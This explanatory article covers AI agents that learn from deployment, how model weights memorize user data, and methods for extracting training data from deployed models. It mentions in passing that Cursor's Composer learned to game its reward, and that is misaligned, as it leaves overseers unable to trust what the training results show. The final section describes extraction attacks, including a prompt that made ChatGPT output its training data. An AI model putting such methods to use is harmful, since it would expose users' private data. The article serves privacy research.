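# Model Weights as Data Stores in AI Agents That Learn From Deployment

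## How agents learn from use, and what it means to call weights a data store

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a file system or a web browser. Usually a company trains the model, releases it and leaves it unchanged until the next version comes out. Some companies now collect the conversations, corrections and reactions of an agent's users, train the model on them and put the changed model back into service, in one case several times a day. This is deployment-time learning, meaning lasting changes to an agent that come from its use after release.

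Learning from use changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Something one person types in the morning can therefore slightly alter the weights behind everyone's answers by evening. These weights hold traces of user data and work partly like a database, but one without access rules for individual records or a delete command. How well that comparison holds depends on how training changes the weights.

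### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. The text available to it at each step is its context. Every step also uses the model's weights, and a small model has several billion of them.

Training sets their values. The training program runs the model on a batch of text and measures the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the tokens that really followed. For each weight, the program then works out how a small change would affect the loss. These values together form the gradient, and the update is

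new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that keeps each step short. Then comes the next batch. The program copies no text into the model. What stays behind from any batch is a slight shift in a very large number of weights, and later batches add their own shifts on top.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific set of examples after the main training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and every update a company deploys is a new checkpoint.

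Fine-tuning on examples presupposes that somebody has good answers to show. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score, the reward, for what the model did. A worked example comes from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user will accept it with a probability of at least 25%. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

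0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25%. A model that maximizes its reward will show nothing below that line.

To move the weights in this direction, Cursor relies on a result known as the policy gradient theorem. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes action a (here, a suggestion) in situation s (the state of the user's code), and R for the reward. The gradient of the average reward is then the average, over the situations and actions that occur, of

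R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the weights. In words, each step makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized actions less likely, in proportion to the reward. The formula works only for actions that the current weights produced. After a single update, all the data on hand come from the model's predecessor, and to get fresh data the company has to put the new checkpoint in front of users. This is why RL on real use tends towards short cycles.

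All of these methods can change every weight in the model. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources, because the developer freezes the main weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In the common LoRA type (low-rank adaptation), the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a LoRA adapter of rank 16, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adds about 131,000, or 0.8%. The company can store the adapter in a separate file and load it, leave it out or erase it without changing the main weights.

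### Where an agent can keep what it learns

An agent with external memory can learn without changing its weights. It writes notes to a file or a searchable store, and the relevant notes go into its context when a similar task comes up. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much a model with frozen weights can gain this way. Their agent served simulated bank customers under rules scattered over about 700 documents, and after each conversation it could add a rule in "when–then" form to the store. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, the open-weights model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times the success rate of the same agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the figure was 2.6 times. Because the same tasks were repeated four times, the test shows more about how well such a store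 helps with recurring problems than about how well it prepares an agent for new ones. The company that employs Tablan and colleagues also makes the memory system. They also found that each of two models improved when it read the notes the other had accumulated, so the stored data can remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced.

A company can also collect conversations over months and use them to train its next model. Cursor did this for Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's service, including records of how developers work with agents. Periodic retraining leaves time to filter the data and test the model before release. Frequent updates to weights that all users share shorten that time to hours.

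The remaining option is an adapter for one user or one organisation. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nightly cycle. During the day, the agent keeps new facts and corrections in its context. Overnight, another model extracts them from the transcripts and writes practice conversations about each one, and the system trains a LoRA adapter on these conversations. The agent starts the next day with an empty context and the knowledge stored in the adapter's weights.

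Letta, a company that builds agents with external memory, describes a dilemma between personal and shared weights. A developer can either maintain a separate model for each of millions of users, or train one model on everyone's private experience and risk leaking one user's information to another. Adapters lower the cost of separate models, but Letta points out that developers designed them for offline training and testing, not for continuous updates.

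### One update cycle: Cursor's Composer

Composer is Cursor's own agent model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at the user's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains it on live use. Software in the editor records how users respond to the deployed checkpoint, and data pipelines turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The training program uses the rewards to calculate how to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if the results show no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

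Developers normally train coding models in simulated environments. Live data is attractive mainly because the person directing an agent is much harder to simulate than the computer it uses. Feedback also arrives quickly, within an hour of a suggested edit, because most interactions are still short. But the feedback is noisy, so each training step needs a large batch to show any progress. Each update therefore blends sessions from very many people, which helps privacy by diluting each person's contribution but also hurts it because the finished weights don't record whose sessions caused which changes.

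Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time a user waits) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor margins of error. Persistent edits and dissatisfied messages are close to the reactions that the loop rewards, and Composer at times learned to game its reward, so the figures are better evidence that the method changes the behaviour it targets than that the code improved. The tests before each release guard against lost ability, but Jackson and colleagues mention none that looks for users' text in the new weights.

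Tab's training cycle is even shorter. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and within two hours of releasing a checkpoint, Cursor has enough reactions to train the next one, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

### What products do in late 2026

Cursor is still the exception, and Letta names its Tab model as the one notable case of a production language model whose weights keep changing after release. More recently, in May 2026, Dennis and colleagues wrote that production assistants overwhelmingly leave user weights frozen, and at the end of October Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static. All three groups offer an alternative, so they have a reason to emphasize that deployed models don't keep learning, but they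 would have little reason to overlook a rival whose model did.

SpaceX's AI unit has owned Cursor since August 2026, and the editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *Cursor wird Grok Build*). Composer 2.5 was already in service on 5 November, according to the incident record in outages.live's *Cursor* (2026). The A/B figures are for version 1.5, and they do not establish that the new owner still runs the five-hour loop.

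Most agents that appear to learn from their users rely on external memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads notes from text files in the project folder. When a conversation becomes too long for its context window, it replaces the older part with a summary. ChatGPT's memory feature also adds stored notes to the context.

User data can still enter frozen weights later, through periodic retraining. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to train on the chats of individual ChatGPT users unless they opted out. In August of that year, Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and extended data retention to five years for those who agreed. Both companies excluded business customers by default. Data may also travel further than the user expects. *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, an article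 in The Information, reports that this concern arose while SpaceX was still acquiring Cursor. The investigation does not establish that any data moved, but it suggests that Cursor's own engineers could not immediately rule it out.

### In context or in weights

Whether more products follow Cursor depends partly on whether weight updates are worth the effort. Tablan and colleagues list what puts organisations off: the training infrastructure, the risk that new training destroys old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and the need for new evaluation and safety checks after every update.

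Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through context with learning through weight updates under equal conditions. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a financial database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Without any learning, the agent solved 28.8% of the tasks. It solved 49.4% with the best variant of keeping earlier attempts in context, 37.0% with RL updates to an adapter, and 51.6% with both together. Another weight-update method, which trains the model to imitate the answers it gives after seeing hints, scored slightly below the agent that learned nothing.

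Context and weight updates also affected the agent's behavior differently. With earlier attempts in context, the agent looked up less because it already had the facts about its environment, but it also skipped checks it needed. In the last database task of one run, it submitted all 16 attempts without running a test query. With RL added, the rate of test queries recovered as the run went on. The agent thus got facts about its environment mostly from the context and working habits from the weight updates. If this division held in general, a developer could keep user-specific information in text, where it is easy to delete, and train only habits into the weights. However, the streams were short, with 21 to 44 tasks each, and in the longest one weight updates alone did marginally better than context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on an adversarial instruction-following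 task, in which weight updates did better.

Dennis and colleagues aim to store the facts themselves in the weights. They generated ten long software-development conversations and asked 1,146 questions about them. With the full conversation in its context, the model answered 90.1% correctly. After three rounds of summarizing, each followed by new work, it answered 36.8% correctly. With the trained adapter and no context, it answered 80.4% correctly. Summaries are a weak baseline, and a searchable store of notes might have done better. Still, the result shows that deliberate training can store a user's details in weights fairly reliably, and the training data included details as specific as the internal address of a project's database server.

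Developers also have reason to move memory from text into weights, because context is limited and takes computation every time the model reads it. *The sleep framework* builds on *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which proposes one phase that moves knowledge from the context into long-term weights, then another that trains the model on material it generates itself. Even Letta, whose business is external memory, expects developers to eventually distil such memories into weights.

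### Weights compared with a database

| Operation | Database | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Adds one record at a known place | Shifts many or all of the numbers, often from many users' data at once |
| Read | Returns the record, or nothing | Returns a probable answer, right or wrong |
| Restrict access | Sets rules for each user and record | Offers the same weights to everyone who can query the model |
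| Delete | Removes the record | Has no equivalent command |
| Audit | Lists the contents and logs each access | Has no list of contents |

Deliberately storing facts in a model's weights takes effort. Dennis and colleagues generated about 20 practice conversations for each extracted fact and trained on the whole set eight times. Whether training also stores user data by accident is harder to judge. In the policy gradient formula, the user's code is the situation s, and training makes the model's own suggestion a more or less likely. However, a coding model's suggestions often repeat names and whole lines from the surrounding code, so rewarding a suggestion can also reinforce parts of the user's text.

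Reading facts from weights is unreliable. The models that Dennis and colleagues trained failed on about one question in five, and a model that lacks a fact will often make up a plausible answer, where a database would return an empty result. A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. The untrained model, which had no access to the conversations, still got 11.8% of the questions right, and 31.8% of those about the user's preferences, presumably because many developers prefer the same things.

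Access rules do not apply to individual parts of a model's weights. A company can train the model to refuse certain questions, or filter its output, but this controls the answers and not which parts of the weights each customer may read. Separate adapters restore coarse access control, since the company can load each one only for its owner. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, although Jackson and colleagues present these as a way to fit local coding patterns and do not discuss access.

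External memory and weights differ most in how they handle deletion. In external memory, Letta writes, forgetting means deleting the tokens, though copies and summaries can complicate this. Erasing a chat from a company's logs does not change a checkpoint already trained on it. The company can go back to an older checkpoint, but it then loses everything the model has since learned from other users. Auditing is hard for a similar reason. Training logs, if the company keeps them, show which sessions went into an update but not what the model retained from them. To find that out, an investigator has to test the model's behaviour.

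Model weights resemble a database in some ways that matter for privacy. What a model has learned persists after the session ends, and a suitable question can retrieve it. Anyone who copies a checkpoint file also copies what the model has learned. But the storage is lossy, and it has no fixed place for each item. The weights that reproduce one customer's function name also help the model write code for everyone else, so an engineer cannot simply find the numbers that hold the name and set them to zero. The database comparison therefore fits a personal adapter, which a developer trains to store one user's facts, better than it fits Composer's shared weights, which Cursor trains for general skill and where any user data that remains is a by-product.

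## What an update memorizes, and how that changes with later updates

When training leaves user data in shared weights as a by-product, nobody chooses which details remain. Which ones do depends on how far an update had to move the weights to predict a piece of text, and on how later updates change those weights.

### How one gradient step favours one text

Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on a user's message that contains the words "the side door code is 4071". The loss on the message is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Before fine-tuning, no digit is more likely than another, so if each digit is one token with a probability of 0.1, the whole code has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

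The gradient pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A nearly certain token, with p = 0.99, gets a push of 0.01, while each digit of the four-digit code, with p = 0.1, gets 0.9. The least predictable parts of a message, which are often the private ones, therefore cause the largest changes. Modest changes also compound, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If training raises each digit's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the code becomes 16 times as likely. At 0.9 per digit, the model completes the sentence with the right code about two times in three.

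The same step also affects other texts. Write g for the gradient of the loss on this message and h for the gradient on some other text. After a small step on the message,

loss on the message falls by about learning rate × (g · g)

loss on the other text falls by about learning rate × (g · h)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If two texts need similar changes to the weights, g · h is positive, and training on one improves the prediction of the other. General skill builds up this way, since thousands of messages all help the model predict grammar or Python syntax. No other message helps it predict 4071, so the code depends on its own updates.

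Repetition matters for the same reason. Each copy of the message adds a training step in its favour every time training goes through the data, so four copies and three passes make twelve steps. A larger model also has more weights to adjust for one text without disturbing its other predictions. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier measurements on ordinary text, which show that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies and of prompt length. Removing duplicates from the training data cut the output of memorized text about tenfold.

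Developers who fine-tune on conversations often compute the loss only on the model's reply, not on the user's message. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the memorization of secrets. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails and included some examples whose target reply ended with a made-up four-digit code. In some runs, the draft email in these examples also contained the code, while in others it had a placeholder instead. Models trained with the placeholder could learn to recall the code reliably, but models that could copy it from the draft failed to recall it once the researchers removed it, even after a great many repetitions. The factor 1 − p explains the difference. When the code is in the draft, the model already gives it a probability close to 1, so little is left to learn.

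An access key that a user pastes into a session and the agent copies into a file should therefore be memorized less strongly than a detail the agent has to fill in unprompted, but it may still be recoverable. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that models memorize some personal information that appears only in the inputs, because the input still affects the gradient that training computes on the reply. Small, specialized datasets reduced the risk but did not remove it.

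### Canaries and exposure

Nobody knows in advance which of millions of user details a model has kept, so testers plant their own. A canary is a made-up secret placed in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the standard method and used it on Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion model. The tester chooses a format, such as "my number is" followed by nine random digits, puts one such sentence into the data and trains the model as usual. Afterwards the tester ranks all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. The exposure of the secret is

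exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, log₂ of its rank is zero and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. If it ranks 1,000th, log₂ of its rank is about 10, which is subtracted from 29.9 to give an exposure of 19.9 bits.

*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, interprets exposure as how much the model reduces the uncertainty of guessing a secret. An attacker who tries numbers in the model's order finds a secret ranked 1,000th on the thousandth attempt, while guessing without the model would take half a billion attempts on average. A number that was never in the training data gets a random rank. Its exposure averages about 1.4 bits and reaches 10 bits only about once in a thousand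 cases, so a high exposure is unlikely to be due to chance.

Exposure measures rank, however, and the top-ranked number among a billion can still be too improbable for the model ever to output it. A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times, even those that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure. But when every canary appeared twice, exposure fell to the level of chance. The frequent canaries had presumably taught the model to connect a code with a sender, which made the rare ones easier to learn. If a company plants a few canaries and finds no memorization, the result may therefore reflect its choice of canaries more than whether the model memorized its users' data.

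Real details pose another problem, because a model can predict a name or an address correctly without having stored it. *TRAP* (2026) handles this by splitting the data into halves, fine-tuning one model on each half and comparing how well the two predict the same sensitive words. If only the model trained on a name predicts it well, that model has memorized it, but if both do, the name is predictable from general patterns.

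### How much a set of weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data a model can store in total. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. A standard compression method can encode a sequence in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. They counted the reduction from 704 bits as the amount memorized.

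The total saving grew with the datasets, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no training data.

Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the 3.6 bits alongside an earlier estimate of about 2, measured using made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 from a different test with random data. The 3.6 figure is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

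At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so the model cannot have kept most of that text word for word. In their own tests on real text, memorization per example fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity, as general patterns replaced individual examples. These are averages, though, and a string that is rare, unpredictable and often repeated can take up far more than its share of the capacity.

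Storage space does not limit a personal adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to LoRA adapters and found that they store between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits each, it can hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data, enough for about 2.4 million random ten-digit numbers. The facts that Dennis and colleagues train into an adapter overnight would fill a tiny fraction of this. Capacity also depends on which layers the developer adapts. With the same number of weights, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Developers also prefer to adapt the layers that process tokens separately because doing so gives better accuracy.

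### How often a personal detail has to appear

Fine-tuning may memorize much less than a model's capacity allows. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how many times a personal detail must be repeated in training before a model reveals it. They fine-tuned adapters for four models of one to two billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data, and training went through the data three times. They then prompted each model with the text that had preceded a detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the output.

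The share of details that came out varied widely between models. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 16% after 5 appearances to 64% after 10 and 95% after 20. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 47% after 5 appearances and 88% after 10. Almost none came out of Gemma-3-1B up to 10 appearances, but 62% did at 50. The share at 50 was 46% for VaultGemma-1B, which Google trained from the start with a mathematical limit on the influence of any single text.

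Each frequency group contained different details, so some groups might have had details that were easier to memorize. Noor and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at every frequency. The model output none of them after one appearance, 36% after 5, and 98% after 50.

These rates come from conditions that favour memorization. The input stopped just before the address, so the model had to supply it, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found strong recall in that case. The attacker also had the exact preceding text. But repetition is normal in deployment. A developer who works on one project for a month brings the same server names and file paths into hundreds of sessions, and removing duplicate documents does not remove a name that occurs in hundreds of different documents.

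Noor and colleagues also tested whether exposure predicts which details a model will reveal. They paired details that the model revealed with details that it had trained on but did not reveal. The revealed detail had the higher exposure in 69% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A recent membership inference score, which detects whether a record was in the training data, reached 54%. An auditor can therefore establish that a model has memorized its users' data and still be unable to predict reliably whose details it will reveal.

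### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Cursor updates Composer and Tab with reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a model can store little from reinforcement learning. Every token of a supervised example provides information, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, so only the reward is new in each episode. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so a training run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If an episode is thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token than supervised fine-tuning.

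Tan and colleagues tested this by training the same small adapter with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest. On three-digit addition, both methods reached about 94% accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while GRPO stored about 57.

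The gap was wider for planted secrets. In this test, the adapter learned to read details out of staff records, but the answers to some questions were random numbers that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. For a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, of which at most 10 matched by chance. It never sampled an eight-digit secret, so the model was never rewarded for producing one.

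*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). User data can enter RLHF at three stages: initial supervised fine-tuning, training a second model to predict people's ratings, and the reinforcement learning itself. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, models memorized data from RLHF less than data from supervised fine-tuning.

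The one-bit limit, however, applies only to what the model learns from the reward. Information also enters the weights through the other parts of the policy gradient formula, the situation s and the action a. In a deployed agent, both can contain a user's code, however small the reward signal is. The addition test shows this effect on a small scale, where GRPO did store some training answers because the model often produced them unaided and a rewarded sample contains the full answer.

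Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that an update can store even text that had nothing to do with earning the reward. They trained six open models with GRPO on knowledge questions and rewarded only the final answer. The reasoning before a correct answer often contained false statements, and the reward reinforced them along with the rest of the reasoning. In multiple-choice tests, the models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the update. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the change was 0.17 points. The effect was almost the same when the model had retracted the statement later in the same reasoning. If an agent repeats a user's details in its reasoning before it solves a task, an update could store those details in the weights in the same way. However, the effect is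 small, and picking a statement from a list is much easier than producing it unprompted.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the reassuring argument. The researchers gave models only the formatting that opens a conversation, which developers add only in the later stages of training, and let them continue. They collected 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths model trained by reinforcement learning, and found that some reproduced training questions word for word. This is hard to explain, because the training rewards the model's answers and never the questions. They also found that many training questions had become more probable after the reinforcement learning, some by a factor of a million, but they could not identify the mechanism.

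Some of those questions may have been in Qwen 2.5's training data, and Open-Reasoner-Zero started from that model. That would explain some of the word-for-word copies, but not the rise in probability during reinforcement learning. Part of the rise may come from learning how such questions are usually worded, which would also make similar questions outside the training set more probable. Comparing the training questions with similar ones left out of training would separate this effect from memorization of specific questions.

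Barbero and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, whose developers publish their supervised fine-tuning data. A search for near-identical strings found almost no training examples in the model's outputs, while a comparison by meaning found at least ten times as many. In one case, the string search missed a reproduced maths problem and solution because the model had changed the incorrect answer options in the multiple-choice list. Comparison by meaning suits know-how, such as how a company structures its code, but the string search remains the relevant test for a phone number, because only the exact digits count.

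For agents trained with reinforcement learning, the risk therefore depends on what the agent tends to write. A random secret that it would never produce is fairly safe, but names and code that it writes in session after session are more exposed. The agent often copies these from the user's files, though, and models in the supervised tests memorized little of the text they copied.

### Forgetting

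For a later update on an unrelated text, g · h is close to zero but rarely exactly zero, so the effects of thousands of such updates add up and disturb what the weights store. New data constantly restores general patterns but not the door code.

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting by running privacy attacks on examples at increasing numbers of steps after their last use in training. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) formally defines forgetting in terms of a given attack, a success rate α and a number of steps k. A training method forgets an example if the attack succeeds at a rate of at most α once k steps have passed since the method last used the example. Jagielski and colleagues found that ordinary image, speech and language models do forget in this sense, but also showed that in the worst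 case a model can keep an example forever.

Forgetting protects early data more than later data, so in a loop like Cursor's, the people most exposed at any moment are those whose sessions went into the latest updates. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries seen a few times very late in training could leave a stronger signal than canaries seen many more times early on.

The false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal tracked did not fade in this way. Models still recalled those from early in training after a second full pass over the data. But the second pass used the same questions, so the models could produce and reinforce the same statements again. The result therefore does not show that the statements would have survived training on other material.

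### Data that surface later

If an old private detail and a new text look alike, their product g · h can also be clearly positive, and training on the new text then makes the old detail more probable. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that this happens often. They took email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron, inserted each one exactly once into a collection of Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the training, prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its outputs for the addresses.

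Some addresses could be extracted at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on them. Some of these remained extractable, while others stopped being extractable, and a few of those became extractable again later. Other addresses could be extracted only at a later checkpoint, even though the model had not trained on them again. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization. It made up as much as a third of all memorization, and later in training it was about three times as common as memorization at the first checkpoint after training on an address. Tests with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B showed similar trends.

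To test whether any further training would have made these addresses surface, Borkar and colleagues took four of them and repeated the intervening training seven times each with fresh data. On average, an address surfaced in only 36% of the repetitions, so the content of the new data mattered. They then took all 177 addresses that had surfaced late in their runs, removed every text containing the names in those addresses from the intervening data, and trained again. Only 10 of the addresses still surfaced. An address such as john.mccarthy at some provider could therefore surface because the model had since trained on texts about other people called John or McCarthy.

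The model may have produced an address without having stored it. Many email addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a common domain, so a model trained on enough names could put one together by chance, even one that appears in its training data. Training a second model without the address, as in the method of *TRAP*, would show how often this happens. The difference matters little to the person whose address appears, but deleting that person's data would help only if the model had stored the address.

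New participants also raised the risk for existing ones. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting point, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later model on 10% more. When the models picked each next token at random from the 40 most probable, the one trained on half of the addresses gave out 57 of them and the one trained on all of them gave out 283. Addresses from the first tenth came out over seven times as often from the last model as from the first, although they appeared no more often in its training data. The growth was less steep when the models always chose the most probable token. A user who has agreed to training can therefore become more exposed when other people agree later.

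Removing some people's data also exposed other people's. Borkar and colleagues deleted every extracted address from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and repeated the test with the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but others did that hadn't before. It took four rounds until the prompts produced no more. Earlier work on image classifiers had named this the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorized data exposes the next. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

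Training twice on the same data never gives quite the same model, so some new addresses would be expected by chance. Borkar and colleagues therefore retrained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after a deletion output more addresses than these did in every comparison. Retraining without the deleted data is exact unlearning, the most thorough form of deletion, yet it protected some people while exposing the addresses of others.

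A privacy test on a single checkpoint can therefore be correct but soon out of date. In a loop as fast as Cursor's, weights that pass a test in the morning are replaced by the afternoon, and an address that no prompt could extract may surface after the model trains on a batch of similar names. Borkar and colleagues conclude that audits should cover the entire training history, not just the latest stage. They also found that the addresses that surfaced after a deletion had already been unusually probable under the original model. A tester could in principle list such borderline cases in advance, though the 69% that Noor and colleagues measured for exposure suggests that the list would miss many addresses that surface and include many that never do. Making the list would also require the company to keep old user data, including data it might otherwise have deleted. Canaries avoid the need to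 keep that data, but they are a useful test only if they resemble what users type.

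## Getting user data back out of a deployed model

In a canary test, the tester looks for a secret they planted and already know. Someone who wants another user's data usually doesn't know what it says, and has to find it using whatever the product returns.

### What an attacker can see

In the most restricted case, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists what the main commercial interfaces reveal. GPT-4 and Gemini returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, and Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models returned them for the top five. GPT-5 and Claude returned none.

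An attacker who sees only the model's text output can collect memorized passages by querying it many times. An attacker who also sees token probabilities can test a guess directly, for example by checking whether "4071" is more probable than other codes after "the side door code is". Someone who holds the weights can do this for any text, without limits or logging, and can also train the model further.

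*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attack that trains a copy of the model with reinforcement learning to reconstruct candidate texts. Texts from the original training data are easier to reconstruct. Such attacks are usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On competition maths problems planted in a model's later training data, the attack reached 0.859, which was 7.6% better than a standard score based on token probabilities. Weights can therefore hold traces that ordinary queries don't reveal, so finding no user data through the product's interface doesn't show that the checkpoint file contains none.

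Users of a closed product normally see only text. Employees with access to checkpoints have the weights, as does anyone who steals a checkpoint. A company that publishes an adapter gives everyone the adapter's weights.

### Sampling and ranking

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed on GPT-2 how to extract training text without knowing in advance what to look for. The attacker has the model generate many samples, with or without a prompt. Most samples are new text, so the attacker must then pick out the memorized ones. High probability alone is a poor guide, because any language model gives high probability to predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's probabilities with a separate reference, such as another language model. If a person's fax number is far more probable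 under GPT-2 than under the other model, it probably came from GPT-2's training data.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" examined 1,800 highly ranked samples of GPT-2's output and found that over 600 contained word-for-word training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. With the best combination of sampling and ranking methods, 67% of the samples contained such text. One sample included a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted strings each appeared on only one web page, though a page can repeat a string many times.

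GPT-2 still seemed to leak very little, since these samples made up only about 0.00001% of its training data. But when researchers prompted other models with the openings of training texts, they found that the models had memorized roughly 1% of their training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) attributed most of this gap to how researchers checked the outputs. Earlier researchers had searched the web by hand, so they missed most of the training data their attacks had extracted. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and automatically searched the published training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. They found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different matching sequences per model.

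An attacker looking for private chats has no such index to search, so if the model outputs a real customer's project name, the attacker may think the model made it up. But the attacker can check access keys and phone numbers by trying them.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked the model then behind ChatGPT, which at first appeared to output almost no training data. They then found a prompt that stopped it from responding in its chat style and made it output training data 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples. They identified these by searching nine terabytes of public web text, so they could not count any training data that was never published. The prompt did not work on any other production model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publication.

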